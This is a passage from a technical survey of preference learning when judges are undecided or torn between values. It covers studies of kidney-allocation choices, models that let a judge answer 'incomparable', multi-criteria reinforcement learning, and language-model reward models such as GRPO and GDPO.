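People who had the option used it for about 30 per cent of their answers. If we discard those answers, the majority patient gets 89 per cent of the votes. If we split them equally between the two patients, the majority patient gets 77 per cent. The figure in the group that had to choose was 83 per cent, and McElfresh and colleagues found that it differed significantly from both. If the groups were otherwise alike, and the option did not change any other answers, about 71 per cent of the would-be coin flips went to the majority patient when people had to choose. So forced answers from undecided people are neither pure noise nor the same as decided answers. (The significance test treats 15 answers from one person as independent, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.)

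Some of this indecision arises without conflict. McElfresh and colleagues report that when two patients were identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other had four, people who had to choose overwhelmingly picked the one who drank less. Most people who were also allowed to flip a coin did so. No attribute favours the heavier drinker, so a Pareto judge would prefer the lighter drinker. In Flanigan and Si's model, the judge is indifferent because the total evidence is small. Another possibility is that people think one drink a week should not decide who gets a kidney.

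In a second study, each person answered 40 questions about patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. There were 132 people who could flip a coin, and 26 of them never did, which left 106 to analyse. McElfresh and colleagues fitted several models to half of each person's answers and tested them on the other half:

| Model of when the person flips a coin | People it predicted best |
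|---|---|
| Neural network with no stated reason | 30 |
| The difference in utility is small | 29 |
| Both patients have high utility | 22 |
| The difference in utility is large | 11 |
| Both patients have low utility | 8 |
| Standard logit model | 5 |
| At random | 1 |
| Neither patient is better on every feature | 0 |

The model closest to the Pareto comparison, in the last row, was not the best fit for anyone. The most successful simple model was a single utility with a threshold, like Luce's judge in the previous section. The counts are uncertain because each model was fitted to only 20 answers, and the success of the large-difference model is hard to explain, as McElfresh and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the result counts against the idea that people are torn whenever one option is better on some attributes and worse on others.

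The problem is less serious for Flanigan and Si, whose judge can accept a small disadvantage in exchange for a large advantage. They describe conflict as a mixture of two models in the table, one where the difference between the options is small and one where both options have high utility. But McElfresh and colleagues did not test that mixture, so we don't know whether it works on real answers.

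### Answers that change from day to day

People who have to choose while torn may answer the same question differently another day. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people about pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session's 60 questions included the same six pairs, and the researchers varied the order of the patients and features to make the repeats harder to notice. The larger of their two studies analysed answers from 52 people.

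The measure of stability was how often each person gave their more common answer, so someone who tossed a coin every time would score a little above 50 per cent. On three pairs where almost everyone agreed, average stability was at least 99 per cent. On three controversial pairs, it was between 86 and 88 per cent. Only five of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six.

Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. On the controversial pairs, people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. For one pair, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual choice. The number of features on which the patients differed did not explain the changes either, since the patients in one of the stable pairs differed on all five.

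Boerstler and colleagues also fitted an additive utility to each person's answers. On the controversial pairs, answers were less stable when the two patients had similar totals (the correlation between stability and the gap in totals was 0.43). This fits the idea that people are torn, but Bradley-Terry predicts it too, because a judge with one utility makes more mistakes on close pairs. To tell the two explanations apart, a study would need pairs with the same κ but different r, like the mother and the bicycle in the example. If conflict matters, people should find the high-r pairs harder, even though the difference is the same.

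The six repeated pairs cannot provide that test. In two of the three stable pairs, one patient was at least as good on every feature (assuming that a longer wait and less obesity count in a patient's favour), so those pairs involved no conflict. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a later study that Keswani also led, is better suited because it deliberately varies the number of trade-offs across its six repeated pairs. It repeats each pair twice within a session as well as across sessions, which can help to separate momentary noise from a real change of mind.

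The instability also affects what a learner infers. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of a person's sessions and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. With logistic regression, two models of the same person agreed on 83 per cent of pairs on average. Models of two different people, each fitted to all of that person's sessions, agreed on 78 per cent.

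Much of the disagreement between models of the same person could come from having only 60 answers per session. When Boerstler and colleagues simulated a judge who followed a fixed rule without mistakes, models from different sessions agreed only 89 per cent of the time. Models of real people agreed less often than that, which suggests that a learner may infer noticeably different values depending on which day it questions someone.

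### What forced answers cost

Flanigan and Si use simulations to estimate how badly forced answers mislead a learner. Each decision has five candidates with five features each, and every feature is a random number between 0 and 1. The judge has one priority per feature, and the simulations use 40 randomly drawn sets of weights. The learner is given the features and has to find the weights. It uses active learning, which means that at each step it draws 50 random pairs of candidates and presents the judge with the pair whose answer is expected to reveal the most.

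The learner assumes that the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, but the judge does so only when neither indifferent nor torn. When indifferent or torn, the judge decides in one of three ways: tossing a coin, following the most important priority that favours either candidate, or picking the candidate who is more like the judge. The thresholds for indifference and for being torn are both 0.25.

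| How the judge settles hard questions | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows the top priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the most similar candidate | 2.6% | 39% |

The average loss is the utility the learner loses through its choices, as a share of the average gap between the best and worst candidates. The worst-case loss is the most utility the learner could lose in a single decision, as a share of the largest possible gap.

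The average losses are small because random candidates usually differ enough that slightly wrong weights still pick a good one. The weights themselves are much less accurate. Their total error was between 14 and 24 per cent of the maximum possible, so they misrepresent how much the judge cares about each feature.

The distortion depends on how the judge decides when torn. When the judge followed the top priority, the learner gave that priority 0.13 too much weight on average, and overestimated it in 38 of the 40 runs. When the judge favoured similar candidates, the estimates shifted towards the judge's own features in 35 runs. Coin tosses pushed the weights in neither direction, but they caused a larger worst-case loss than following the top priority, because a learner that overrates the top priority at least errs in favour of something the judge cares about.

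All of these losses compare the learner's choices with the option with the highest weighted sum. Flanigan and Si say they do not claim that the judge prefers that option. When the judge is torn, it is debatable whether choosing the option with the slightly lower sum is a loss.

### Letting the judge report indecision

The obvious remedy is to let the judge say "I'm torn" or "I don't mind". Flanigan and Si compare three learners. One gets forced answers from a judge who settles every hard question with exactly the noise that Bradley-Terry assumes, which is the best case for forced comparisons. Another lets the judge report indecision but discards those answers, and the last one learns from them. With both thresholds at 0.4, the results were:

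| Learner | Total error in weights after 100 questions | Average loss after 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answers | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| Discards indecision | 0.34 | 1.8% |
| Uses indecision | 0.014 | 0.03% |

The learner that used undecided answers brought its total error below 0.05 after about 25 questions, while the learner with forced answers still had an error of 0.16 after 100. The learner that discarded undecided answers did worst, because the remaining answers are not a random sample. At thresholds of 0.6, its error was still 0.62 after 100 questions.

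Letting a judge report being torn can help the learner estimate the judge's weights. Suppose there are two priorities with weights w and 1 − w, one option is better by 1 on the first priority, and the other is better by 1 on the second. Then r = 1 and κ = 2w − 1. If the judge is forced to choose and makes no errors, the learner finds out only whether w is above or below one half. If the judge can also report a conflict and τ_κ is 0.4, the learner finds out whether w is between 0 and 0.3, between 0.3 and 0.7, or between 0.7 and 1.

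With five attributes in the cupcake case, the answer "both" gave the learner little information because a Pareto judge gives it for most pairs. Here the judge is torn less often, and the learner can choose questions whose answers are hard to predict. When the thresholds were so high that the judge was undecided about almost everything, the learner with forced answers did better.

Two further results make the method more practical. The learner did almost as well when the judge could only report being undecided, without saying whether the reason was indifference or conflict. It also learned just as fast when it had to estimate the thresholds along with the weights.

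However, the simulations may exaggerate the benefit. Flanigan and Si point out that real people might overuse the extra answer to avoid effort, and that the gain may be smaller if the learner cannot choose the questions. In the model, noise affects the boundary between preference and conflict, but the simulated judge never says "indifferent" by mistake. A learner can therefore get error-free information about the weights by asking questions close to the threshold τ_r, where real people would make mistakes.

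### Priorities about a whole rule

Even a judge who is never torn can mislead a learner who asks about one case at a time, because some priorities concern the pattern of decisions across cases. For example, a judge may want nobody to end up with too little, each group to get its fair share, or the rule to treat similar people alike. Which decision best serves such a priority in one case depends on what happens in the others.

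Flanigan and Si show this with two goods and two possible recipients. Here the goods are food parcels, and the recipients are a relative of the judge and a stranger. A rule assigns each parcel to one of them, so there are four possible rules. The judge gives equality a weight of 1 − ε and family a small weight, ε. The last column uses ε = 0.1.

| First parcel, second parcel | Equality | Family | Weighted sum |
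|---|---|---|---|
| Relative, relative | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Relative, stranger | 1 | 1/2 | 0.95 |
| Stranger, relative | 1 | 1/2 | 0.95 |
| Stranger, stranger | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now the learner asks, "Who should get the first parcel?" without saying who will get the second. Equality favours the relative if the second parcel goes to the stranger, and the stranger if it goes to the relative. If the judge averages over these possibilities, equality contributes +1 and −1 equally often, so its effect cancels out. Flanigan and Si prove that it also cancels out under any other way of combining the possibilities that does not depend on their order.

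Family always favours the relative, so it alone determines which way the judge leans, for both parcels. A learner who assumes that each case has its own utility can fit these answers perfectly with a judge who cares only about family. It therefore gives both parcels to the relative, and the loss compared with the best rule is

(1 − ε/2) − ε = 1 − 3ε/2

With ε = 0.1, this is 0.85. The worst possible rule, which gives both parcels to the stranger, loses 1 − ε/2, or 0.95. As ε shrinks, the judge cares more about equality, but the learner still picks the same rule, and that rule's loss gets closer to the worst possible.

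More answers of the same kind would not help, because a judge who cares mostly about equality gives the same pattern of answers as a judge who cares only about family but makes more mistakes. The learner could tell these judges apart only if it already had the judge's error rate.

The cancellation here is exact because the example is symmetric, but partial cancellation can be just as misleading. Suppose the judge wants the first recipient to get 55 per cent of the goods and the second to get 45 per cent. The best available rule is to give each recipient one parcel. But when the judge averages over where the other parcel might go, the first recipient comes out slightly ahead for each parcel, so the learner gives both to that person.

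Letting the judge report indecision would not necessarily solve this. If the judge focuses on the strongest argument for each side instead of the average, equality provides strong evidence both for and against the relative. With ε = 0.1, r is 1.85 and κ is only 0.05, so the judge would report a conflict at almost any positive threshold. But this judge is not torn about the rule and would readily say that each person should get one parcel. The learner would do better to ask about both parcels together.

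Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe their priorities in words, turning the descriptions into utilities, and then using comparisons to learn the weights. Knowing that equality is one of the judge's priorities would help where single cases reveal something about its weight, but in the parcel example they don't, so the learner would still need to ask about whole rules.

### Combining partial preferences into one utility

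Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI alignment, has proposed the opposite approach of combining everything a person cares about into one utility function. Armstrong starts from partial preferences, which are simple judgements a person makes while imagining a situation, such as "this painting is better than that one" or "that was embarrassing". A learner can bring them out with short hypothetical questions. People also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about how to reason and which of their preferences should count. Armstrong would use these to help weight the partial preferences and resolve contradictions, then build a single utility function from the result.

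One of Armstrong's examples is the fire at Notre-Dame, which threatened a relic said to be part of the True Cross. Suppose ten firefighters could save it, but there was a 10 per cent chance that all ten would die. Armstrong's reasons to save the relic include its history and the millions of people who would value it. The reasons against are that the risk is roughly equivalent to one certain death and that the firefighters are probably young. Armstrong decides against the rescue, but would choose it if the risk were lower or the relic more valuable.

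This is a good case for combining. A judge with strong reasons on both sides can reach an answer by thinking, and the answer changes sensibly when the facts change. In a quick survey, the same person might have reported a conflict, and a learner that treated this report as final would have missed the answer. The kidney studies offer limited support for this. People who had to choose seem to have leaned towards the majority patient even when they would rather have flipped a coin. But in Boerstler and colleagues' study, the less stable answers were also slower, so a few extra seconds of thought did not settle those questions.

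The choice between the mother and the strangers is harder for Armstrong's plan. With the weights used earlier, the mother scores 0.5 and the strangers 0.4. If the true weights were 0.4 for family and 0.5 for lives, the strangers would score higher. The earlier weights would then have a total error of 0.2, which is smaller than the errors of 0.28 to 0.48 that forced answers caused in the simulations. A system that acts on the combined utility could therefore make a grave decision because of a measurement error, and the risk would not be visible in the single number. The priority model's output would at least show that the two sides were close and that a lot was at stake on both.

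On the other hand, the priority model gives no decision when the judge is torn, and one is still needed because the trolley will hit someone either way. Flanigan and Si themselves use a weighted sum to judge how good a rule is. The two approaches are also closer than they first appear, because a judge is torn in the priority model when a moderate change in the weights would change which option the sum favours. Someone who follows Armstrong's plan could keep a range of weights instead of a single set, and ask the person again whenever different weights in the range give different answers.

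Some people would reject both approaches. A person may believe that nobody should weigh a parent's life against the lives of any number of strangers. If Armstrong's plan gives this belief a weight like any other, enough strangers can outweigh it. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that their model has no category for values that a person refuses to trade, so it can only approximate such a refusal with a very large weight.

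Armstrong's plan has an advantage for priorities about whole rules, because a utility function can score entire outcomes, including how equal they are. But this helps only if the hypothetical questions describe whole outcomes. If each question covers only one parcel, the combined utility will leave out equality too.

A learner could test whether combining a person's utility functions is justified by estimating the weights from easy questions and then asking the person to think carefully about the hard ones. If the weighted sum predicts their considered answers, the person probably had a rate of exchange between their values all along. If they remain torn, or reach answers the sum does not predict, the learner has no good reason to treat the sum as their view.

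## Reinforcement learning when the judge may answer "incomparable"

Acting on a person's values is a practical problem for a machine when the person stays torn after careful thought. Reinforcement learning is a common way to train such machines. An agent, such as a program that drives a car, takes a series of actions and receives a number called a reward after each one. It learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes its expected total reward.

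Good reward functions are hard to write by hand, so developers often learn them from comparisons. The judge watches two recordings of the agent's behaviour, called trajectories, and says which is better. The utility of a trajectory is the total reward along it, and the learner usually fits the rewards with the Bradley-Terry model. The agent then trains on the fitted rewards. (This total adds up moments in time, which is a separate matter from whether the judge adds attributes.)

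Suppose one of two drives is faster, the other is safer, and the judge cannot say which is better. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that forcing a comparison here can make a fully rational judge look only partly rational. Drago and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Miguel Costa-Gomes and others, in which people who could put off a decision chose more consistently than people who had to decide.

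### What a model of four answers should predict

Behind the four answers that Drago and colleagues allow ("better", "worse", "indifferent" and "incomparable"), they assume d attribute utilities. The learner knows d but not the utilities. Let δ be the list of differences u_i(a) − u_i(b) between two trajectories. A model of the judge turns δ into a probability for each answer, and they require the following of it:

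- If a is ahead on every attribute by the same amount, "better" becomes the most likely answer as that amount grows without limit. If a is behind on every attribute, the same holds for "worse".
- As the differences shrink to zero, "indifferent" becomes the most likely answer.
- If a is ahead on some attributes and behind on the others, all by the same amount, "incomparable" becomes the most likely answer as that amount grows.

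These requirements are weak, since they concern only extreme cases. Even so, Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more attributes, no model can meet them and also have a convex loss. The loss, as a function of δ, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the judge's answer.

The proof considers the line δ = (x, −x), where trajectory a is better by x on one attribute and worse by x on the other. Far out in both directions, "incomparable" must be the most likely of the four answers, so its probability approaches a limit above one quarter and its loss approaches a finite limit. The loss is convex, and a convex function with finite limits in both directions is constant. "Incomparable" therefore has the same probability p everywhere on the line, including the middle, where the trajectories are equally good. "Indifferent" must be more likely than "incomparable"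 there, so p is less than one half.

If the probability of "indifferent" approached a positive limit at one end, convexity would stop it from ever rising above that limit. But the limit is below p, and the probability in the middle is above p. So the probability of "indifferent" must approach zero at both ends, which leaves 1 − p for "better" and "worse" together. Each of them must stay below p there, so each has a probability above 1 − 2p, which is positive. By the earlier argument, both are flat too. Then three of the four probabilities are flat, so the fourth is as well. "Indifferent" therefore has probability zero even in the middle, which contradicts the second requirement.

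### An extension of Bradley-Terry

Drago and colleagues propose a model that gives each answer a score:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Better | (δ_1 + ... + δ_d) / 2 |
| Worse | −(δ_1 + ... + δ_d) / 2 |
| Indifferent | α |
| Incomparable | γ D(δ) + β |

The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four. D(δ) measures how unequal the differences are. If m is their average, then

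D(δ) = √((δ_1 − m)² + ... + (δ_d − m)²)

The parameters α and β set how readily the judge says "indifferent" and "incomparable", and γ > 0 sets how sensitive the judge is to conflict. With one attribute and no "incomparable" answer (β = −∞), the model is a version of Bradley-Terry with ties that Roger Davidson published in 1970. Removing "indifferent" as well leaves the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

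With two attributes, D(δ) is |δ_1 − δ_2|/√2. For γ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0, the probabilities in per cent are:

| δ | Better | Worse | Indifferent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 73 | 1 | 16 | 10 |
| (3, 1) | 56 | 1 | 12 | 31 |
| (2, 0) | 31 | 4 | 19 | 46 |
| (0, 0) | 22 | 22 | 35 | 22 |
| (2, −2) | 5 | 5 | 8 | 82 |

The third row looks wrong because the most likely answer is "incomparable", even though the first trajectory is better on one attribute and equal on the other. This happens because D(δ) depends on the size of the attribute differences as well as their signs. Drago and colleagues show that with two attributes, γ must be below 1/√2 (about 0.71) to guarantee that "better" is more likely than "incomparable" whenever one trajectory is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. With three attributes, γ must be between about 0.31 and 0.61 to meet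 both this condition and the earlier requirements. With four or more, no value of γ meets them all.

When γ is below 1/√2, the model allows some trading between attributes, like the priority model for moral judgements. For example, at γ = 0.5 and β = 0, "better" is more likely than "incomparable" as long as the loss on one attribute is less than about 17 per cent of the gain on the other. When γ is 1/√2, the judge accepts no loss, as in the Pareto comparison.

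The table also shows that the loss for the answer "incomparable" is not convex. It is 1.54 at (0, 0) but only 0.20 at (2, −2) and at (−2, 2), so a learner that starts from equal utilities can reduce the loss by moving toward either point. Both directions work because the answer shows that the attributes conflict, but not which trajectory is better on which attribute. If the learner resolves this differently for different pairs, the choices may be inconsistent, and a method that only takes steps that lower the loss can get stuck. The other three answers don't cause this problem because their losses are convex.

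### What the answers determine

Dividing the probability of "better" by the probability of "worse" gives exp(δ_1 + ... + δ_d). The learner can therefore work out the difference in the sum of the attribute utilities from how often the judge gives these two answers. The rows for (2, 2) and (3, 1) have the same odds, about 55 to 1, because the differences in each row add up to 4. The learner can then work out the size of the conflict, γD(δ), from how often the judge says "incomparable".

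With two attributes, the sum and the size of the conflict determine the separate utilities except for two ambiguities. First, they don't show which utility belongs to which attribute, as with the cupcakes. Second, only the product γD(δ) affects the answers, so a sensitive judge with small conflicts gives the same answers as a less sensitive judge with large ones. For example, if the true γ is 0.5 and the learner assumes 1, it infers utilities of (4, 2) instead of (5, 1), which gets the sum right but halves the conflict.

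With three or more attributes, infinitely many sets of utilities fit the answers equally well. With three, each trajectory can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its utilities. Rotating all the points around the line on which the three coordinates are equal changes neither the sums nor D, so it changes none of the answers. For example, a half turn replaces each utility with twice the average of the three utilities minus its original value, which turns a difference of (3, 0, 0) between two trajectories into (−1, 2, 2). The trajectory that was better on one attribute and equal on the rest is now worse on that attribute and better on the others, but the model predicts the same four probabilities.

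The theorem behind these results assumes that each attribute utility is a weighted sum of known features of the trajectory and that the comparisons are varied enough. With k features, the learner needs at least k(k + 1)/2 different comparisons, or 325 for 25 features. It also needs two comparisons whose feature differences point in the same direction but differ in size, so that it can separate β, the judge's general readiness to say "incomparable", from the effect of real conflict.

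The learner can always recover the sum, even from a judge who often refuses to choose, because the model derives "better" and "worse" from the sum. Under a Pareto likelihood, such as the one Benavoli and Azzimonti use for cupcakes, the answers depend on each utility separately. As the flats example showed, changing the units of one attribute can change how the sum ranks the options without changing any of an error-free Pareto judge's answers. If someone fits Drago and colleagues' model to such a judge, the total will therefore reflect the model's formula rather than any rate of exchange the judge has.

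### How errors shrink with more data

Drago and colleagues bound the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and the fitted probabilities of the answers. If the learner finds the best possible fit to N comparisons, the bound shrinks as 1/√N. It grows in proportion to the number of features, and going from two attributes to three nearly doubles it. If no setting of the parameters describes the judge exactly, the learner approaches the closest setting at the same rate.

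Since the loss is not convex, the learner may find only a local minimum. The bound then has an extra term that is proportional to how often the judge answers "incomparable" and does not shrink with more data. So the guarantee is weakest for judges who report many conflicts, although the actual error may be much smaller than the bound.

With two attributes, a learner can avoid this problem. Once it fixes which trajectory in each incomparable pair is ahead on the first attribute relative to the second attribute, the remaining optimization is convex. For a fixed number of features, the number of consistent ways to make these choices grows only polynomially with N, so the learner can solve the convex problem for each and keep the best solution. Drago and colleagues leave an efficient method for three attributes as an open problem.

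They also assume that the learner knows the number of attributes, d. Finding the smallest number of utilities that explains a given set of preferences and conflicts is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. A designer who has told the judge to consider speed and safety can reasonably set d to 2, but the judge may also care about comfort.

### Policies learned from the recovered rewards

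An agent can train on the recovered rewards by maximising a weighted sum of them. (The section on choosing an action covers which policies a weighted sum can reach.) Drago and colleagues show what happens when the answer probabilities are exactly right but the ambiguities remain.

With equal weights on the recovered rewards, the agent learns a policy that is also best for the sum of the true rewards. With two attributes, if the learner's assumed γ is not too small, any other weights on the recovered rewards correspond to some weights on the true ones, but the range of true weights may be narrower. In the example where the learner assumed 1 instead of 0.5, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on the recovered rewards have the same effect as 0.7 and 0.3 on the true ones, and putting all the weight on one recovered reward has the same effect as 0.75 and 0.25. Each policy the agent learns there is a reasonable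 compromise, but it will never learn the policy that suits someone who cares almost entirely about speed.

If the learner assumes too small a γ, the effective weight on an attribute can become negative, and the agent will then try to do badly on it. Overestimating γ is therefore safer than underestimating it.

With three attributes, negative weights can appear even when γ is right. After the half turn described above, putting all the weight on the first recovered reward is equivalent to weighting the true rewards by −1/3, 2/3 and 2/3. An engineer who believed this first reward represented safety would train the agent to be unsafe.

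If the weights are close to equal, no other policy beats the learned one on every true attribute, because a rotation cannot make any of the weights negative. This holds, for example, when one attribute has a weight between one third and two thirds and the other two share the rest equally. For more extreme weights, the guarantee is only approximate. If the learner has the right γ, some other policy may be better on every attribute at once, but not by more than a quarter of the largest range of any attribute.

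### A grid world

Drago and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with an agent that moves for 20 steps on a five-by-five grid. The simulated judge uses two conflicting criteria, time spent in the bottom-right cell and closeness to the top row. In a second version, the judge also favors keeping away from two obstacles. The learner receives 5,000 comparisons between random pairs from 2,000 trajectories, and the results are averages over ten runs.

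With two attributes, the learner recovered both rewards well. One was high in the bottom-right cell and nearly constant elsewhere, and the other fell steadily from the top row to the bottom. With three attributes, the learner mixed the rewards together. Part of the penalty for being near an obstacle appeared in the other two rewards, and the reward for being near the top was also positive in the bottom-right cell, even though that cell is as far from the top as possible.

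The simulated judge followed the same model that the learner fitted, and the learner was given the correct γ. The example therefore shows that the ambiguity appears even under ideal conditions, but it cannot show how people would use the fourth answer.

### Asking about one attribute at a time

A learner can avoid rotations and swaps by asking separately which drive is faster and which is safer. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for choosing among policies in this way. The method records how often people prefer one policy to another on each attribute. The designer then specifies a target set of acceptable results, such as winning at least 40 per cent of comparisons on both comfort and speed. The method looks for a policy, or a random mixture of policies, whose results against its toughest rival policy come as close as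 possible to the target set.

If the target set is convex, finding this mixture is a convex optimization problem. For a given accuracy, the number of comparisons needed grows linearly with the number of attributes and with the square of the number of policies. Bhatia and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in general.

They tested the idea with five simulated driving policies. Fifty people on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk compared every pair, saying which car was less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to crash, and which they preferred overall. Policy C won the overall comparison and also won under all nine weighted sums of the criteria that the researchers tried, including one with the weights people said they used.

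Bhatia and colleagues chose two target sets before collecting the data, which gave two mixtures of policies, R1 and R2. R2 switched at random between policies, using policy E about 65 per cent of the time and C about 31 per cent. A second group of 41 people compared the mixtures with the original policies, and 66 per cent preferred R2 to C, but 71 per cent preferred C to R1.

The result for R2 is interesting because none of the other four policies had beaten C overall. If a mixture were only as good as the average of its parts, R2 should have lost. But the evidence is weak. The p-value was 0.03 for one of two mixtures, and a standard correction for testing both would put it just above the usual threshold of 0.05. R1's failure also shows how much the outcome depends on the target set. Asking people about single attributes does not show how much speed they would give up for safety, so the designer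 has to decide that trade-off, and Bhatia and colleagues warn that a wrong choice could lead to unexpected behaviour.

### One reward model for each teacher

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. Its system learns a separate reward model from each of several teachers and trains six policies, each on a different weighted sum of the learned rewards. It collects more comparisons from the teachers as the policies improve. The teachers could be different people, or one judge answering a different question for each reward model.

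In the main experiments, the teachers were programs that each combined several attributes into a weighted sum. For a simulated running robot, teacher A gave a weight of 0.6 to speed and 0.4 to saving energy, and teacher B did the reverse. The learner therefore recovers each teacher's total instead of the separate attribute utilities. If it knew the weights, it could calculate the utility of speed as three times A's utility minus twice B's, but this would magnify any errors in its estimates.

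Across four tasks, LEMUR came closer than the other methods to matching the performance of an agent trained on the teachers' true utilities. On the running robot, it achieved more than 90 per cent of that agent's return even when the weights were as far apart as 0.9 and 0.1. The next best method was PbMORL, which trains one reward model on the pooled answers of all teachers. The table compares the two methods on three tasks. Hypervolume measures how good and how varied a set of policies is, and the rank correlation measures how well the learned rewards match the teachers' true ones.

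| Task | Hypervolume: LEMUR | Hypervolume: PbMORL | Rank correlation: LEMUR | Rank correlation: PbMORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | 3.7 million | 2.3 million | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Running robot | 48.6 million | 49.0 million | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Robot arm closing a drawer | 2.4 million | 3.0 million | 0.52 | 0.23 |

LEMUR was clearly better on the hopping robot. On the other two tasks, and on a fourth with a lunar lander, the differences in hypervolume were within the variation between runs.

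Two simpler agents, one trained on the average of the teachers' learned rewards and one on a single reward model of their pooled answers, made almost no progress. Adikari and colleagues take this as evidence against combining conflicting rewards. But the average of A and B weights speed and energy equally, which is close to what either teacher wants, so a well-trained agent should have satisfied both fairly well. The simpler agents also had only one policy each, whereas LEMUR had six that learned from one another's experience. Removing this sharing hurt performance more than any other change the researchers tried. The scoring also favours sets of policies, because it uses the best result for each teacher from any of the six, and the two teachers' results may come from different policies.

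### What the separate questions cost and settle

LEMUR normally used 3,900 comparisons per teacher for the running robot, though 260 were enough for adequate policies. In a small test with people, two of the researchers acted as teachers, one preferring fast running and the other calm, low-effort movement. Each answered 200 questions in under 30 minutes. At that pace, 3,900 questions could take almost ten hours, and a single judge would have to repeat this for every attribute. The test produced visibly different ways of running, but Adikari and colleagues did not measure how satisfied the teachers were. Teachers could skip pairs they found incomparable, so the system again discarded the answers that Drago and colleagues want to use.

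The judge must also be able to consider one attribute while ignoring the rest, which is easy for speed but harder for something like how considerate a driver is. Another approach is to tell the judge how much weight to give each attribute before asking for a comparison. Drago and colleagues object that the judge would then have to put numbers on the attributes and combine them as instructed. LEMUR's programmed teachers answer questions of this kind, with slightly different weights each time, although Adikari and colleagues show that the system still works without them.

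In return, each answer is about a known attribute, so the learner can fit each attribute's utility with the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. This makes the loss convex again when the utilities are linear.

We still can't tell from these answers how the judge trades the attributes off, or whether the judge does so at all. The units aren't comparable either, because Bradley-Terry measures each utility relative to how often the judge makes mistakes about that attribute. If the judge is better at spotting differences in speed than in safety, the fitted differences in speed will look larger. Adding the two fitted utilities would then give speed extra weight only because it is easier to see.

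A learner could ask both kinds of question. The four answers would show where the judge is willing to trade one attribute for another and where the attributes conflict, and a few questions about single attributes would identify which utility is which. For example, the differences (3, 0, 0) and (−1, 2, 2) lead to the same four probabilities, but the learner can tell them apart by asking the judge which trajectory is better on the first attribute.

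## Reward models that score language-model answers

Developers of language models use preference learning on a much larger scale, and most of them reduce the judge's concerns to one number. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns that number. The judge may be a person or another language model that follows written principles.

Suppose a user asks how to get rid of mould in a bathroom, and a judge scores three answers from 0 to 10 on three attributes:

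| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Accuracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: detailed steps, one of which mixes cleaning products that give off toxic gas | 9 | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| Q: advice to call a professional, and nothing else | 1 | 9 | 5 | 15 |
| R: brief general advice | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

### One overall score

In the simplest method, the judge never scores attributes and only says which of two answers is better. The reward model r is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a number, and the learner adjusts it to minimise

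L(r) = Σ log(1 + exp(r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺)))

where x is the prompt, y⁺ is the answer the judge preferred and y⁻ is the other one. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, so the reward model is a single-utility model like Alice's temperature curve. It covers every prompt and answer at once, and usually pools the comparisons of many judges.

The developer then trains a language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from its original behaviour. In theory, the best compromise gives each answer the probability

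π(y | x) ∝ π_0(y | x) exp(η r(x, y))

where π_0 is the original model and η sets how hard the training pushes. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that this step can magnify small errors in the reward. For example, a gap of 0.1 means that the judge prefers one answer about 52.5 per cent of the time. With η = 20, the same gap multiplies the odds of that answer by about 7.4.

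Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measured how well one score can fit people who disagree. They used 500 topics from a dataset in which five people per topic had each ranked four statements. They described each statement by 768 numbers from a language model and fitted a Bradley-Terry reward that was linear in those numbers. It reversed 17.5 per cent of the pairs on which a majority agreed. Another linear reward, fitted by penalising such reversals directly, reversed only 1.4 per cent. Both figures are for the training data, so they don't show which reward would do better on new statements.

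### Adding attribute scores

A developer can also score the attributes separately and add them:

r = w_h h + w_s s + w_a a

Here h, s and a are the scores for helpfulness, harmlessness and accuracy. A rubric works the same way but replaces these broad attributes with a checklist of items, such as "warns the user to open a window", and adds the weights of the items that the answer satisfies.

With equal weights, each of the three answers about mould has a reward of 15. The formula for π then leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, so if the original model wrote P twice as often as Q, the trained model still does. A developer who sees only the total also cannot tell that P needs to be safer and Q more useful.

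The problem is even clearer in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. P, Q and R have equal rewards, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from this prompt.

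*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes normalising rewards separately before adding them, which fixes a related problem. Suppose a model writes two answers, each scored on two yes-or-no rewards. If one answer earns neither reward and the other earns one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the better answer earns both rewards, GRPO gives the same advantages, while GDPO makes them twice as large.

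GDPO still adds the rewards together after normalising them. Answer P gets 1 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, which cancel. Liu and colleagues suggest that GDPO gives non-zero advantages when three answers earn (1,1,0) on one reward and (0,0,1) on another. This is true of each reward separately, but the two sets of normalised values are exact opposites, so they sum to zero for every answer.

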